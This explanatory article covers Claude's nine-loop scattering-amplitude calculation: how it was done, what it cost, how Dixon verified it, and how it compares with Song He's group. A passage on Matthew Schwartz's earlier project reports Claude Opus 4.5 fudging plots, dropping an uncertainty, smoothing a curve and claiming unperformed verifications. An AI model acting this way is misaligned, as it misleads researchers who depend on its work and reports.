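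The reduction from 1.85 million unknowns to 76,000 is the best candidate for an idea of Claude's own. 新智元 describes it as a change of approach after the first attempt ran out of memory. The ingredients were not new, since physicists had used symmetry to shrink the ansatz since the early bootstraps and had used the duality to explain some of the form factor's rules in 2021. But the published eight-loop calculation completed the form factor before applying the duality, whereas Claude used the duality to help find the form factor. That is a useful improvement, though an expert who had run out of memory might well have thought of it too.

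The unpublished programs would show how much else was new. They might organise the functions better, or they might simply translate the papers into Python and have worked because 96 cores were enough. Von Hippel, who thinks the problem needed no novel technique, leans towards the second view. He also points out in 4 gravitons that Anthropic used a public model, so other scientists will probably try it on similar problems and quickly find out if the company exaggerated.

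## How much did people contribute, and what did it cost?

Two physicists at Anthropic, Liam Fitzpatrick and Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, started the calculation with a one-sentence prompt describing the problem. After that, 张 reports, they only asked Claude for regular updates. They told it to keep working and report every four to six hours, or 28 to 42 times a week.

One sentence could be enough to specify the problem because it has a precise name. "The six-particle MHV amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops" refers to a single function, and anyone who looks it up will find papers explaining how to calculate the same amplitude at fewer loops. "Explain why antipodal duality holds" is an even shorter request, but there is no known method for doing it and no obvious way to tell when it has been done.

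### What Claude Science adds

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can write a Python program but cannot run it, so it gets no error message if line 40 has a bug. Claude Science gives Claude a computer, so it can run the program, read the error message, fix the bug and try again. It can also save its results in files instead of keeping everything in one conversation.

Some of the system's other features are useful to a scientist sitting at the screen, but they probably mattered less here because Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma mostly left Claude alone. One such feature, shown by Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, lets a user click on a figure to comment on it and edit the code that drew it in the same window.

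Claude Science also offers *skills*, instructions for particular kinds of task, and connectors to outside tools and databases. AIPOCH's *Claude Science Review* describes a test in which Claude reproduced fourteen figures from a breast cancer paper using only two skills, one for reading PDFs and one for styling figures, and no connectors. AIPOCH, which makes AI tools for medical research, credits the model with the rest of the work. One test in another science is weak evidence, but the nine-loop calculation looks similar because Claude mainly needed to read papers and run code. Most of the credit therefore probably belongs to Fable 5.1 and not to the system around it.

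### What people supplied

The largest human contribution was the method, which physicists had spent more than a decade developing. Von Hippel then listed the nine-loop amplitude as one of four problems worth solving, and Anthropic picked it. It was a good choice because the method was already public and the answer would be easy to check.

Dixon checked the answer but did not steer the calculation. Von Hippel writes in 4 gravitons that Anthropic solved the problem on its own and contacted Dixon afterwards. He had expected the company to talk to an academic first, as AI companies had mostly done until then, and felt "more than a little blindsided".

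Earlier models needed the instruction to keep working. In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Schwartz writes in *vibe physics* that he first gave the leading models a one-paragraph prompt asking for the whole paper, and they all failed. He then had the models help him divide the project into 102 tasks. After finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, Claude said it was ready for the second.

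Schwartz got a paper he was proud of in two weeks instead of the usual year, but it took more than 110 drafts, and he had to check every step. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. It also left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the resulting curve to make it look nicer. The paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to find the error, which Claude corrected once he pointed it out.

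Nobody seems to have done this kind of work for the nine-loop calculation. One reason is that Fable 5.1 is a newer model. Another is that the bootstrap is much harder to fudge, because a mistake usually leaves the equations with no solution, whereas a wrong curve can look reasonable on a plot. Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to run, but the published papers already listed them for the nine-loop calculation.

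Schwartz found that Claude would say it had verified something when it had not, which is another reason not to put much weight on its progress reports. Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma would have learned very little from a report that everything was going well, so they needed Dixon's check whether or not they had watched the run closely.

Anthropic described Claude as "largely unsupervised" in its announcement. That is accurate for the calculation itself if the physicists' messages were as 张 describes them, because those reminders could have been automated. It is less accurate for the project as a whole, since people chose the question, had already worked out the method, and judged the answer. Doctoral students often get the same help from a supervisor, and we still say that they did the calculation.

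The physicists may have contributed some scientific judgment during the project as well as before and after it. The second route was a recalculation of the answer by an independent method. A careful supervisor would suggest such a check, and 张 does not say whether the idea came from Claude or from the physicists. Even if it came from the physicists, it would have been a small part of the work.

### When Claude did it

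Von Hippel published his challenge in a blog post on 7 August and heard at the end of the month that Claude had met it. Anthropic therefore needed at most about three and a half weeks, including the time before it noticed the post. Dixon seems to have found out at almost the same time. 新智元 quotes him as saying that most theorists he knew had long expected language models to change physics but didn't know when it would happen to them, and that it happened to him on 1 September.

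Fable 5.1 came out on the same day, according to 新智元. That date is hard to reconcile with 张, who calls it a public model, and with von Hippel, who says that Anthropic did not use an internal one. If the date is right, the physicists must have used the model shortly before its release, which employees of an AI company can easily do.

A few days' difference hardly matters for the cost or difficulty of the calculation. It would matter if Anthropic had changed the model between the run and the release, because customers would then have a slightly different Fable 5.1 from the one that reached nine loops. The physicists might also have told von Hippel after the first route and run the second in September, with the released model.

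Accounts also differ on whether the run lasted overnight, several days, or a week. These could all be correct if they refer to different parts of the work. The program for the direct route ran for about a week on 96 processor cores, so "overnight" cannot describe the whole project. It could describe a night when Claude worked and sent a report or two while the physicists slept. "Several days" is 张's figure for how long Claude ran continuously. Claude probably spent much less than the total time thinking and writing code, because it had little to do while a long program was running.

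### The bill

The processors were remarkably cheap. Running 96 cores for a week takes

96 × 24 × 7 = 16,128 core-hours

and cost about $100, or 0.6 cents per core-hour. That is low. Large commercial clouds often charge around 5 cents at list price, which would make it about $800, although they sell spare capacity for much less. Many academics would pay nothing directly, because their universities let them use a cluster.

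According to 张, each route cost about $1,000 to $2,000, so the two together cost about $2,000 to $4,000. Von Hippel's figure of about $1,000 is at the low end for a single route. If $100 of each route's cost paid for the processors, the other $900 to $1,900 paid for Claude. This agrees with von Hippel's statement that the language model accounted for 90 percent or more of the computing cost.

| One route | Cost | Share of the total |
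|---|---|---|
| 96 cores for a week | about $100 | 5–10% |
| Running Claude | about $900–1,900 | 90–95% |

Writing the program cost ten times as much as running it, partly because of how language models work. Companies charge for them by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each time Claude runs a command, it has to process the earlier conversation to decide what to do next, including the papers it has read, its own code and the error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that this comes to 100,000 tokens and that Claude takes 2,000 steps. It then processes 200 million tokens, even if it writes only two million new ones. At $5 per million, the reading alone would cost $1,000, though companies usually give a discount on text that the model has just processed. For comparison, Schwartz's whole project used 36 million tokens.

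Processing each token also takes billions of multiplications on specialised chips. The amplitude program ran on ordinary processors, and physicists had already found ways to rule out most of the possible functions, so the program had fewer to process.

Von Hippel finds it "crazy" to use about ten times as much computing power as human-written code would need. But the person writing that code would have to be paid. In October, a job advertisement on Planet Musings (2026), a site that collects blogs about physics and mathematics, offered a postdoctoral researcher £47,665 to £52,430 a year, or roughly $1,200 to $1,350 a week. At that rate, Claude's share of one route cost about 0.7 to 1.5 weeks of a postdoc's pay. Very few postdocs could have written and debugged a nine-loop bootstrap in that time.

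Processors would account for a larger share of the cost at ten loops. If Cai and colleagues' estimate for the form factor also applies to Claude's program, each loop takes at least sixteen times as much computation as the last. The processors would then cost at least $1,600, about as much as Claude cost at nine loops, while Claude might cost less because it could reuse most of its code. At eleven loops the processors would cost more than $25,000.

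The published total does not include the two physicists' salaries, the time Dixon spent checking the answer, or the cost of training Fable 5.1. It may also leave out failed attempts. If Claude needed five tries and Anthropic counted only the last, the real cost of a result would be five times as high, and "one prompt" would be less impressive. Schwartz makes a related complaint about some automated AI scientists, whose developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and call the best one interesting. That complaint applies less here because von Hippel had publicly named the target beforehand, but there could still have been failed attempts that were not counted.

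### How far to trust the account

Anyone with enough expertise can use the published files to test whether the amplitude is correct, but not to find out how Claude produced it. We mostly have to rely on Anthropic's word for details such as whether a physicist helped to debug the program on the third day.

Von Hippel questioned the physicists, but he is not a fully independent source, because Anthropic paid him for his guest post. He says he asked for payment because he is a freelancer and the post took time he could have spent on paid journalism. His rate was about the middle of what he would have earned from that work. He told Anthropic that he would give his own opinion and let it propose only light edits. He signed nothing, not even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could speak freely if the company put pressure on him. Anthropic asked him to clarify a few points and add more about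 the science, and he says his conclusions stayed the same. He does not expect more work from the company.

The payment is probably a smaller problem than the missing logs. A log of the run would contain every message the physicists sent and every command Claude ran, so it could settle most of the questions about human help. Von Hippel has not seen it, and says he would have asked for it if he had been more suspicious. He believed the physicists because they could look up details on the spot when he asked, did not seem to be pushing a polished message, and described nothing he thought was beyond Claude Science. These are sensible reasons to think they were not lying, but weaker evidence that nobody gave Claude a useful hint, because people can easily forget a hint or consider it too minor to mention.

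Anthropic also gave Dixon credits to use its models. This could make him more favorable to the company, but other specialists can check the same formula, and the record Claude broke was his own. In any case, he checked the amplitude and not the logs.

Von Hippel's best argument is still that other scientists can try the same model, which gives Anthropic a good reason to be honest. But only an actual attempt would test Anthropic's account. The calculation by Song He's group is not such a test, because those physicists did most of it with much less help from AI.

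Related evidence from outside the company suggests that Claude improved a great deal after the 110 drafts. In a post on Planet Musings, the physicist Matt Strassler reports that Schwartz has since used Claude to solve new classes of integrals, and has applied them in dozens of projects across many disciplines. Strassler thinks this would have been impossible before mid-2026. However, Schwartz worked with experts in each field, so this work does not show what Claude can do when given only a single sentence.

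Strassler also complains that some scientists get access to AI tools and companies through personal connections. That should be less of an obstacle here, since Fable 5.1 is sold to the public and many research groups can afford a thousand dollars or two. Designing a fair test is harder, because the nine-loop answer is now online. A new run would have to keep Claude from looking it up, and it may be in later models' training data. Testing on the ten-loop amplitude would avoid both problems, but someone would have to pay for the processors.

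## How do we know the answer is right?

Without the logs, we can't be sure how Claude got its answer, but we can still test the answer. Han compares the bootstrap to sudoku. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute.

Linear equations are also easier to check than to solve. Solving a full system with 76,000 unknowns takes about 150 trillion multiplications. Checking the solution by putting it back into the equations takes one multiplication per coefficient, or about 5.8 billion, which is 25,000 times fewer. Someone who doesn't trust the equations can instead compare the finished function with other known facts about the amplitude.

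The checker also doesn't have to follow Claude's reasoning. On Planet Musings, Matt Strassler complains that the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October are so long and hard to read that there aren't enough experts to verify them. The nine-loop amplitude is also enormous, but a computer can do most of the checking.

### What one wrong sign does

The one-loop calculation shows why a mistake usually leaves the equations without a solution. Near the end there was one unknown, c, and we found it from a single term in the collinear limit. The whole limit, with v going to 0 and u + w going to 1, is

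c × [−½ log² v − ½ log²(u/w) − π²/3]

The five-particle amplitude requires exactly the expression in brackets. That gives three equations for c, one from each term, and the solution to all three is c = 1.

If a programmer types +½ log² v by mistake, the first equation gives c = −1 and the other two still give c = 1, so there is no solution. But if the programmer gets the sign of the whole expression wrong, all three equations give c = −1, and the program returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. Checking another limit would reveal the mistake, which is one reason to test the amplitude in several places.

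### Where the two routes agree

张 reports that Claude's direct calculation and the one through the form factor agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. These coefficients presumably belong to a compressed format, in which each one multiplies a whole function from a list. They can't be the individual terms of the symbol, which has over 30 billion terms on the parity-preserving surface alone. If the functions on the list are independent, two amplitudes are equal exactly when all their coefficients are equal.

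The two programs would not agree on 100,000 numbers by luck. If one had lost a row of equations or mixed up two letters, the other would have needed an equivalent bug to produce the same numbers, even though it uses a different alphabet and writes its words in reverse order. The agreement therefore rules out most ordinary programming errors.

Agreement between the two routes is weaker evidence against errors that they share. Both depend on the same literature, so a wrong assumption about the alphabet could affect both. Any near-collinear data would come from the same theory of disturbances on a tube of field lines. Claude also wrote both programs, so it could easily have misread a convention in a paper the same way each time.

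Another problem, familiar from human research, is that someone who already has one answer tends to look for bugs in the second program only until the two agree. Exact coefficients are hard to fudge, but the programmer still chooses which conditions to impose.

The comparison may not cover the whole amplitude either. The form factor gives the amplitude only on the parity-preserving surface, where some functions vanish. If Claude's second route was also limited to that surface, the two results would agree whatever the coefficients of those functions were. Those coefficients can only be tested away from the surface.

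### Dixon's two weeks

Anthropic sent the result to Lance Dixon on 1 September. According to 新智元, which quotes from Dixon's blog post, he spent two weeks checking it and concluded that it was correct.

Dixon was well prepared to check the answer, since the motto of his group's machine-learning project was that it had the tools to verify any candidate answer a machine produced. Claude had used the group's file format, so Dixon's programs could probably read the answer with little conversion. Even an easy check can take two weeks here, because someone still has to work out how a function of weight 18 behaves in each limit, which means following it through many layers of derivatives.

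新智元 does not list Dixon's tests. He most likely checked the limits in which he and Liu had tested the eight-loop amplitude. Physicists already had formulas that cover nine loops for most of these limits. Three of the limits show what such a test involves.

### At the origin

The origin is the point where u, v and w all go to zero. Von Hippel recalls that when his group was finishing the seven-loop paper, it noticed some simple limits and predictions it hadn't used. Most of the group wanted to get the paper out, and he expected them to save some time at best. But Dixon and Georgios Papathanasiou pursued these limits and predictions with Benjamin Basso, and in 2020 the three proposed a formula for the amplitude at the origin to all loop orders.

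Write E for the amplitude with its infinities divided out, added up over all loops. Near the origin, the formula is

log E = −(Γ₁/24) log²(uvw) − (Γ₂/24) [log²(u/v) + log²(v/w) + log²(w/u)] + C

Here Γ₁, Γ₂ and C depend only on the coupling. At one loop, Γ₁ and Γ₂ are both 4g², and the logarithms combine into

−½ (log² u + log² v + log² w)

The one-loop function F agrees, because Li₂(1 − 1/u) approaches −½ log² u − π²/6 when u is small.

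At every loop order, log E contains at most two powers of the logarithms. E itself is the exponential of this expression, so its nine-loop coefficient contains up to eighteen. The terms with eighteen powers come from multiplying the one-loop expression by itself nine times and dividing by 9!, which gives

−(log² u + log² v + log² w)⁹ / 185,794,560

A symmetric polynomial of degree 18 in three logarithms has 274 independent coefficients. The formula predicts all of them, including the 126 for terms of odd total degree, which must be zero. Only three contain new nine-loop information, one each from Γ₁, Γ₂ and C. The others follow from the amplitudes at eight loops and below, so this test also checks the new result against the earlier ones.

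The new contribution to Γ₁ comes from a short formula:

Γ₁ = (2/π²) log cosh(2πg)

Expanding this in powers of g gives 4g² at one loop and about 1.55 billion times g¹⁸ at nine. A small mistake in Claude's amplitude would probably change the nine-loop coefficient.

The formula for the origin is a conjecture, but it agreed with the eight-loop amplitude. The origin does not lie on the parity-preserving surface, so testing the amplitude there can detect some of the functions that the comparison of the two routes may have missed.

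### Nearly parallel particles

The near-collinear test relies on picturing the amplitude as a tube of field lines stretched across the momentum hexagon. As Dixon summarised in a 2021 talk, *Scattering Iteratively with Volodya*, theorists divide the polygon into overlapping pentagons and use integrability to calculate, at any coupling, how a disturbance passes from one pentagon to the next. A hexagon needs only two pentagons. The first creates the disturbance and the second absorbs it.

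In between, the disturbance travels along the tube for a "time" τ, which is about −½ log v. The more nearly parallel the particles are, the smaller v is and the longer the journey. A disturbance with energy ε contributes a factor e^(−ετ), just as in ordinary quantum mechanics with imaginary time. For a single gluon disturbance, the energy is

ε = 1 + ε₁g² + ε₂g⁴ + …

and therefore

e^(−ετ) = e^(−τ) × (1 − ε₁τ g² + ½ε₁²τ² g⁴ − …)

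where the dots include the terms with ε₂ and so on. The factor e^(−τ) is about √v, so this is the first correction to the exactly parallel case. Each additional power of g² brings at most one more power of τ. Creating and absorbing the disturbance costs another factor of g², so the nine-loop correction contains τ⁸ at most. Its coefficient is ε₁⁸/40,320, multiplied by the one-loop strength for creating and absorbing the disturbance and added up over all its possible momenta.

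A checker expands the nine-loop amplitude for small v, divides out the part that remains when the particles are exactly parallel, and collects the terms with √v. A log⁹ v term among these would show that something was wrong. The lower powers of log v test more of the theory because they involve the energy and the strength at higher loops. Terms proportional to v involve pairs of disturbances, including the bound state of two gluons that fixed the last unknown at six loops.

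### A prediction from 2012

In the multi-Regge limit, some of the numbers needed at nine loops have been available since 2012, when the bootstrap had only just reached three loops. In *Single-valued harmonic polylogarithms and the multi-Regge limit*, Dixon, Duhr and Pennington calculated the leading terms through ten loops and the next-to-leading ones through nine.

The limit first follows the amplitude around a branch point, then takes u to 1 and v and w to 0. The part that the BDS formula leaves out then becomes a polynomial in the large logarithm log(1 − u). At nine loops, the leading prediction is for the coefficient of the highest power, log⁸(1 − u), and the next is for the coefficient of log⁷(1 − u). Each coefficient is still a function of a complex number that describes how v and w shrink compared with 1 − u.

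Theorists start from a formula that expresses these coefficients as an integral and an infinite sum. Dixon explained in his 2012 slides how to turn this into an exact function. Each coefficient has to be a combination of polylogarithms from a finite list, all of which keep the same value when you circle a point. To find the combination, the physicists expanded the formula and every function on the list as power series and matched them.

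The multi-Regge and near-collinear tests are not completely independent. In 2014, Basso, Caron-Huot and Sever derived the multi-Regge formula for every loop order from the near-collinear one. But the 2012 predictions for the two highest powers of the logarithm used earlier work by Fadin, Lipatov and Prygarin on high-energy scattering, so those two powers are a separate check.

All these tests are more convincing if Claude did not use the same limits to find the answer. If it did, passing them mainly shows that it put the conditions into the program correctly. Even then, a limit usually gives far more equations than are needed to fix the few unknowns, and the extra equations still test the answer.

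### Numbers to look up

Some checks need only one number from Claude's files. At u = v = w = 1, for example, the trend through eight loops suggests a nine-loop coefficient of roughly +670 million. A value of 6 million or −670 million would be a reason to look for a bug.

Another check uses the simplest of Cai and colleagues' number sequences, which gives −68,015,672,524,800 at nine loops for seventeen copies of √A followed by M_W. Antipodal duality reverses this word and turns it into

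c ⊗ m_u ⊗ m_u ⊗ … ⊗ m_u

with seventeen copies of m_u. Each of the eighteen letters contributes a factor of ½ in the translation, so the coefficient in the amplitude's symbol should be −259,459,200. If it isn't, either Claude's answer is wrong or a pattern that held through eight loops has stopped.

### What Claude's answer confirms

Dixon remarked that his check of Claude's result was also a check of all his group's past work. Dixon and Liu had made a similar point at eight loops, where the tests also supported the results they had started from. A solution at nine loops is further evidence for the bootstrap's unproved assumptions about letters and constants.

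The evidence for antipodal duality is more direct. Claude's direct route reportedly did not use the duality, so its agreement with the other route tests the duality between an amplitude and a form factor at nine loops. The test is not fully independent, because Claude also used the duality to reduce the number of unknowns in the form factor. But if the duality were false, imposing it on the form factor would probably have produced contradictory equations or a result that did not match the direct calculation.

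Claude's test run at eight loops may have confirmed the duality there too. Physicists had used the duality to find the eight-loop answer, and if Claude's run used the direct program, it reached the same answer without using the duality.

### Checks still to come

Comparing Claude's result with the symbols from Song He's group would be the best further check, because different people calculated those symbols with different programs. The group put its results from two to nine loops on the research archive Zenodo on 17 September. 新智元 covers both calculations but mentions no comparison, and nobody seems to have published one since.

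Such a comparison should be fairly simple. Someone would have to extract the symbol from Claude's function, make sure both results used the same letters and divided out the infinities in the same way, and subtract one symbol from the other. This would also test the words containing y's, which the form factor can't test. It would not test the terms with zeta values, which a symbol drops, so the evidence for those would still depend on the limits and on Dixon's check.

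As of early December 2026, there seems to be no research paper about Claude's calculation and no second published check of the complete function. 张 wrote in September that physicists still had to test and digest the details of the method. That will be difficult without the programs, but whether the formula is right is a separate question.

Other physicists may find any mistakes when they use the amplitude. Von Hippel mentions that Nima Arkani-Hamed has been studying how amplitudes behave at very large numbers of loops. Arkani-Hamed's students had been checking their results against Dixon's, which they called the "lanswer".

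## What did Song He's group compute, and who was first?

A few days after Anthropic's physicists contacted Matt von Hippel, he heard from a second team that had reached nine loops, 新智元 reports. Song He of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Theoretical Physics in Beijing led the team, which included two students, Xiang Li and Jirong Jing. Specialists know Song He for the Cachazo–He–Yuan formulas, which give loop-free amplitudes without Feynman diagrams.

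According to 韩, the three computed the symbols of both the MHV and the NMHV six-particle amplitudes at nine loops and then at ten. Claude computed only the MHV amplitude, and only to nine loops, but it found the complete function. Nobody can yet use the group's symbols to calculate an amplitude's value for six given momenta.

The NMHV symbols are the bigger advance. *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* reached six loops for this class in 2019, and Dixon and Liu had a seven-loop result to compare with in 2023. Antipodal duality doesn't help with NMHV, because it connects the form factor only to the MHV amplitude. NMHV also has less symmetry: the MHV function is the same for all six orderings of u, v and w, while the main NMHV function stays the same only when one particular pair is swapped. Requiring this symmetry therefore leaves about half of the candidates instead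 of about a sixth, so the other conditions have to remove more of them.

### Half a trillion terms

The group also obtained the symbol of the three-particle form factor at ten loops, which has 538,819,472,142 terms. At 16 bytes per term, a plain list would take up about 8.6 terabytes.

In 2023 Dixon and Liu used a duality to find the amplitude from the form factor. At ten loops, He's group used the same duality to find the form factor from the amplitude. They dropped every word containing a y from the amplitude's symbol, then translated and reversed the remaining words.

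The number of terms is about what it should be. Cai and colleagues had found that it grows by a factor of about 17.94 per loop. Applying that factor twice to the eight-loop count gives 538.3 billion, and the group's count is 0.1 percent higher. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't test the coefficients, because a wrong symbol that obeyed the same rules about neighbouring letters could have almost as many terms.

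Cai and colleagues' simplest number sequence does test a coefficient. At ten loops the word is nineteen copies of √A followed by M_W, and its coefficient should be 136 times the nine-loop one with the opposite sign, or

9,250,131,463,372,800

Testing the duality itself would require independent information about the form factor. The near-collinear series is a good candidate, since theorists can calculate its terms at any loop order.

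### Symmetry at every step

The calculation builds on several years of programming. Zhenjie Li developed faster algorithms for the bootstrap as a doctoral student in He's group, before he moved to SLAC and calculated the second eight-loop form factor with Dixon. Xiang Li and Xuhang Jiang, a former postdoc in the group, then automated many of the steps. Finally, Xiang Li and Jing worked out how to use symmetry throughout the calculation instead of leaving it to the end.

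It may seem strange that anyone would leave it to the end. If the amplitude is symmetric, why not keep only symmetric functions from the start? The one-loop function shows the problem. Its derivative is

dF = log u d log m_u + log v d log m_v + log w d log m_w

F stays the same when u and v are exchanged, but log u becomes log v. A program that discarded every asymmetric function of weight 1 would lose log u and could not build F. The 2019 calculation therefore made the whole list first and then looked for the symmetric combinations.

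But symmetry also determines how the unsymmetric pieces can fit together. At weight 2, the three possible first letters a, b and c can each be followed by any of the nine letters, which gives 27 unknowns. Suppose we only want functions that stay the same under reordering and mirror reflection. Reflection rules out the nine words that end in a y. In the other eighteen, a ⊗ m_u has to appear with b ⊗ m_v and c ⊗ m_w, all with the same coefficient, and the rest are tied together in the same way. That leaves four combinations:

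a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b + c ⊗ c

a ⊗ b + a ⊗ c + b ⊗ a + b ⊗ c + c ⊗ a + c ⊗ b

a ⊗ m_u + b ⊗ m_v + c ⊗ m_w

a ⊗ m_v + a ⊗ m_w + b ⊗ m_u + b ⊗ m_w + c ⊗ m_u + c ⊗ m_v

So there are 4 unknowns instead of 27. The Steinmann relations remove the a ⊗ b line, and integrability removes the a ⊗ m_u line. The two that remain are, up to a factor, the symbols of the sum of the squared logarithms and the sum of the dilogarithms. The symmetry step in the hand calculation left the same two candidates.

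At higher loops, the program has to keep the unsymmetric functions to build the next weight, but it can sort them by how they change when the variables are reordered. The sum log a + log b + log c is completely symmetric, while log a − log b and log b − log c turn into combinations of each other. Other functions are antisymmetric, meaning they change sign when any two variables are exchanged. The bootstrap's rules treat u, v and w alike, so their equations never mix these types, and a computer can solve for each type separately.

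韩 describes the group's method only in general terms, as using the symmetries of a huge problem to split it into smaller ones. Standard mathematics gives an idea of how much this could reduce the work. If nearly all the functions lack any symmetry of their own, a system with n unknowns splits into one with n/6 symmetric unknowns, one with n/6 antisymmetric unknowns, and two identical ones with n/3 mixed unknowns, of which only one has to be solved. If few of the coefficients are zero, so that the number of steps grows as the cube of the number of unknowns, this takes about 22 times fewer steps.

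It also saves memory. The last step in building the nine-loop list might involve about 300,000 unknowns, by the same rough extrapolation as for Claude's direct route. A full table would need 720 gigabytes, but the largest of the smaller tables only 80. Mirror reflection would divide the problem further. This makes it easier to see how the group could build its list of candidates on a single workstation.

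Once everything was ready, the group's nine-loop calculation took less than half a day for both classes. After further improvements, the group finished both classes at ten loops within a day. Even if the workstation had as many cores as Claude's direct program used, half a day would be only a fourteenth of the computing time in Claude's week. Some of the difference may be because SymPy is slow and because Claude also had to find the constants.

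He cautioned that these running times leave out the time spent developing the theory and algorithms, writing the programs and preparing the input data. The same caution applies to Claude, which started from published papers, but it wrote its own programs and still finished within about three and a half weeks of the challenge.

He's group plans to add the new method to AsymBoot, its software package for such calculations, so that other projects can reuse it. This could be more useful than the record. Anthropic has published Claude's answer but not the code, so anyone who wants to extend Claude's method has to write their own.

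### What GPT-6 did

The group had help from OpenAI's GPT-6. 新智元 reports Dixon as saying that GPT-6 calculated some of the constraints within a framework that people had built, and von Hippel also says that it assisted the group. Song He told 韩 that AI had helped with the tedious calculations needed to impose physical conditions and had automated some of the workflow.

In the collinear limit, for example, v goes to 0 and u + w goes to 1, so the letter 1 − u becomes w, 1 − w becomes u, and 1 − v becomes 1, whose logarithm is zero. Someone has to make replacements like these in every candidate function, collect the remaining terms, and turn them into equations for the unknown coefficients. These steps are conceptually simple once the condition is known, but there are thousands of candidates and several limits, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong.

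The researchers chose the problem, developed the algorithms and the symmetry method, and decided which conditions to use. Much of this was the students' work, which Song He considers more important than the record. Jing had just finished an undergraduate degree at Ningbo University when the project began, and started graduate school only in September.

It is unclear how much of the code GPT-6 wrote, or how often the researchers had to correct it. As with Claude, the only evidence of who did what is the account of the people involved. Even so, He's group could probably have imposed the conditions without GPT-6, only more slowly, whereas Anthropic's physicists would have had no program without Claude.

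| | Claude | Song He's group |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes | MHV | MHV and NMHV |
| Form of the answer | Complete function | Symbol |
| Loops | 9 | 9 and 10 |
| What people did | Posed the problem and asked for progress reports | Developed the method and algorithms and ran the project |
| What AI did | Wrote and ran the programs, using published methods | Helped to impose conditions and automate steps |
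| Hardware | 96 processor cores for the direct route | One workstation for building the candidates |
| Running time | About a week for the direct route | Under half a day at nine loops, within a day at ten |
| Made public | 25 September | 17 September for MHV at nine loops; 1 October for NMHV and ten loops |

### Who was first?

The two projects overlapped almost completely:

- **End of August:** Anthropic's physicists told von Hippel that Claude had finished.
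- **1 September:** They sent the result to Dixon.
- **Early September:** Von Hippel heard from He's group.
- **17 September:** He's group put its symbols from two to nine loops on Zenodo.
- **25 September:** Anthropic announced Claude's result.
- **1 October:** *China Science Daily* reported the group's NMHV and ten-loop results.

Dixon heard about both before the public did. He joked that first a machine had scooped him, then a team of humans and a machine.

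These dates make it very unlikely that either side copied the other. Dixon had Claude's answer sixteen days before the group published its data, and Anthropic published nothing until eight days after that. Both sides had the same papers to work from, and several people in the field had been trying to reach nine loops, so it is not very surprising that the two results came so close together.

By publication date, the usual standard for scientific priority, He's group was first to nine loops, but only for the symbol of the MHV amplitude. The title of the Zenodo record, "The symbols of six-gluon MHV amplitudes through nine loops", does not mention NMHV. Claude was first to the complete MHV function, and nobody else seems to have published one since.

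Who finished first is less certain. Claude's result reached von Hippel a few days before the group's did, but the group may have had its symbol for some time before writing to him. A gap of a few days matters mainly because Anthropic's announcement is about beating a record.

How much the symbol should count is partly a matter of taste. Von Hippel says in 4 gravitons that the other group got "most of the result", which seems fair, since the symbol contains most of the structure that physicists want to study. But someone who wants to calculate numerical values needs the function. Claude's result is therefore the first complete nine-loop amplitude, but not the first nine-loop result.

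Von Hippel's challenge is easier to judge, because he wanted to see what an AI could do and only Claude did most of the work itself. Song He's group wasn't trying to meet that challenge.

Specialists have so far credited both. In an October paper, Dixon and colleagues cite both Claude's web page, with "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author, and the Zenodo record. Neither side seems to have published a paper about its calculation. The October lecture notes *The Disordered Universe 2025* still give eight loops as the limit for both six-particle amplitudes and three-particle form factors.

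As of early December 2026, Claude holds the record for the MHV amplitude as a complete function, at nine loops, and He's group holds the record for its symbol, at ten loops. The group also holds the ten-loop records for the symbols of the NMHV amplitude and the form factor. The highest-loop result for the complete NMHV function still appears to be the seven-loop one that Dixon and Liu used in 2023.

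The group may be able to turn its symbols into functions. At eight loops, known conditions fixed nearly all the missing terms. In November, Song He (2026) did this for a smaller problem, the first correction to the planar limit of the three-loop form factor, in *Simplicity of the three-point stress-tensor form factor beyond the planar limit*. Only one coefficient remained unknown at the end, that of ζ(2) times a two-loop function, and a rule about last letters fixed it. Ten loops would require fixing many more coefficients, in functions of weight 20.

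## How did physicists and the press respond?

Lance Dixon, who held the record and had been hoping to break it himself, wrote on his blog that he was not heartbroken. 新智元 quotes the post in Chinese translation.

One was that his group had been expecting something similar. It was already training transformers to predict amplitudes at higher loops, and had the tools to check whatever a machine came up with. Claude is also a transformer, Dixon pointed out, just perhaps a million times bigger. (At that scale, even the smallest of the group's networks would have 4.5 trillion parameters. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so this is only a guess.)

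The group's transformers predicted coefficients from others that were already known. Claude, also a transformer, instead wrote programs that solved the bootstrap's equations, as a postdoc would have done. Its success suggests that the conventional method could still produce new results.

Dixon's other reason was that Claude had used methods he and his collaborators had developed. That is a good reason for someone already known for those methods, but it would be less comforting to a student who had planned a thesis on nine loops.

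Kyle Cranmer, who had worked with Dixon on the transformers, seems to have taken it a little harder. He wrote on X that he had just found out Anthropic had scooped their group and was still digesting the news. He was not very surprised, but he wished the group had had the time and resources to do it.

The calculation cost only a few thousand dollars, so money for computing was probably not the main obstacle. The group would have needed somebody with time to do the work, and could not have bought access to Fable 5.1 before September. Anthropic's physicists had the model early and could leave it running for days.

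### Recipes and principles

Dixon considers it a great triumph that language models can carry out physicists' complicated recipes and organise the calculations. He thinks it will be more profound when they start proposing new physical principles before people do. 新智元 renders this as the moment when AI will truly touch the human soul, though Dixon's original English may have been plainer.

An editor at *Science and Technology Daily* made a similar distinction in a note below 张's report, writing that AI had completed a difficult calculation within a framework that people had already built, but had not discovered new physics. The editor called AI a strong partner that does not yet pose new problems or create new models.

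That is a fair description of the nine-loop calculation, but carrying out recipes can also lead to principles. Physicists found antipodal duality, one of the field's most surprising recent ideas, by comparing two finished calculations. Cai and colleagues found their number sequences by following up a neural network's unexpected success. An AI that carries out enough recipes may well be the first to notice the next pattern, though it may not be able to explain it. Nobody has yet explained antipodal duality.

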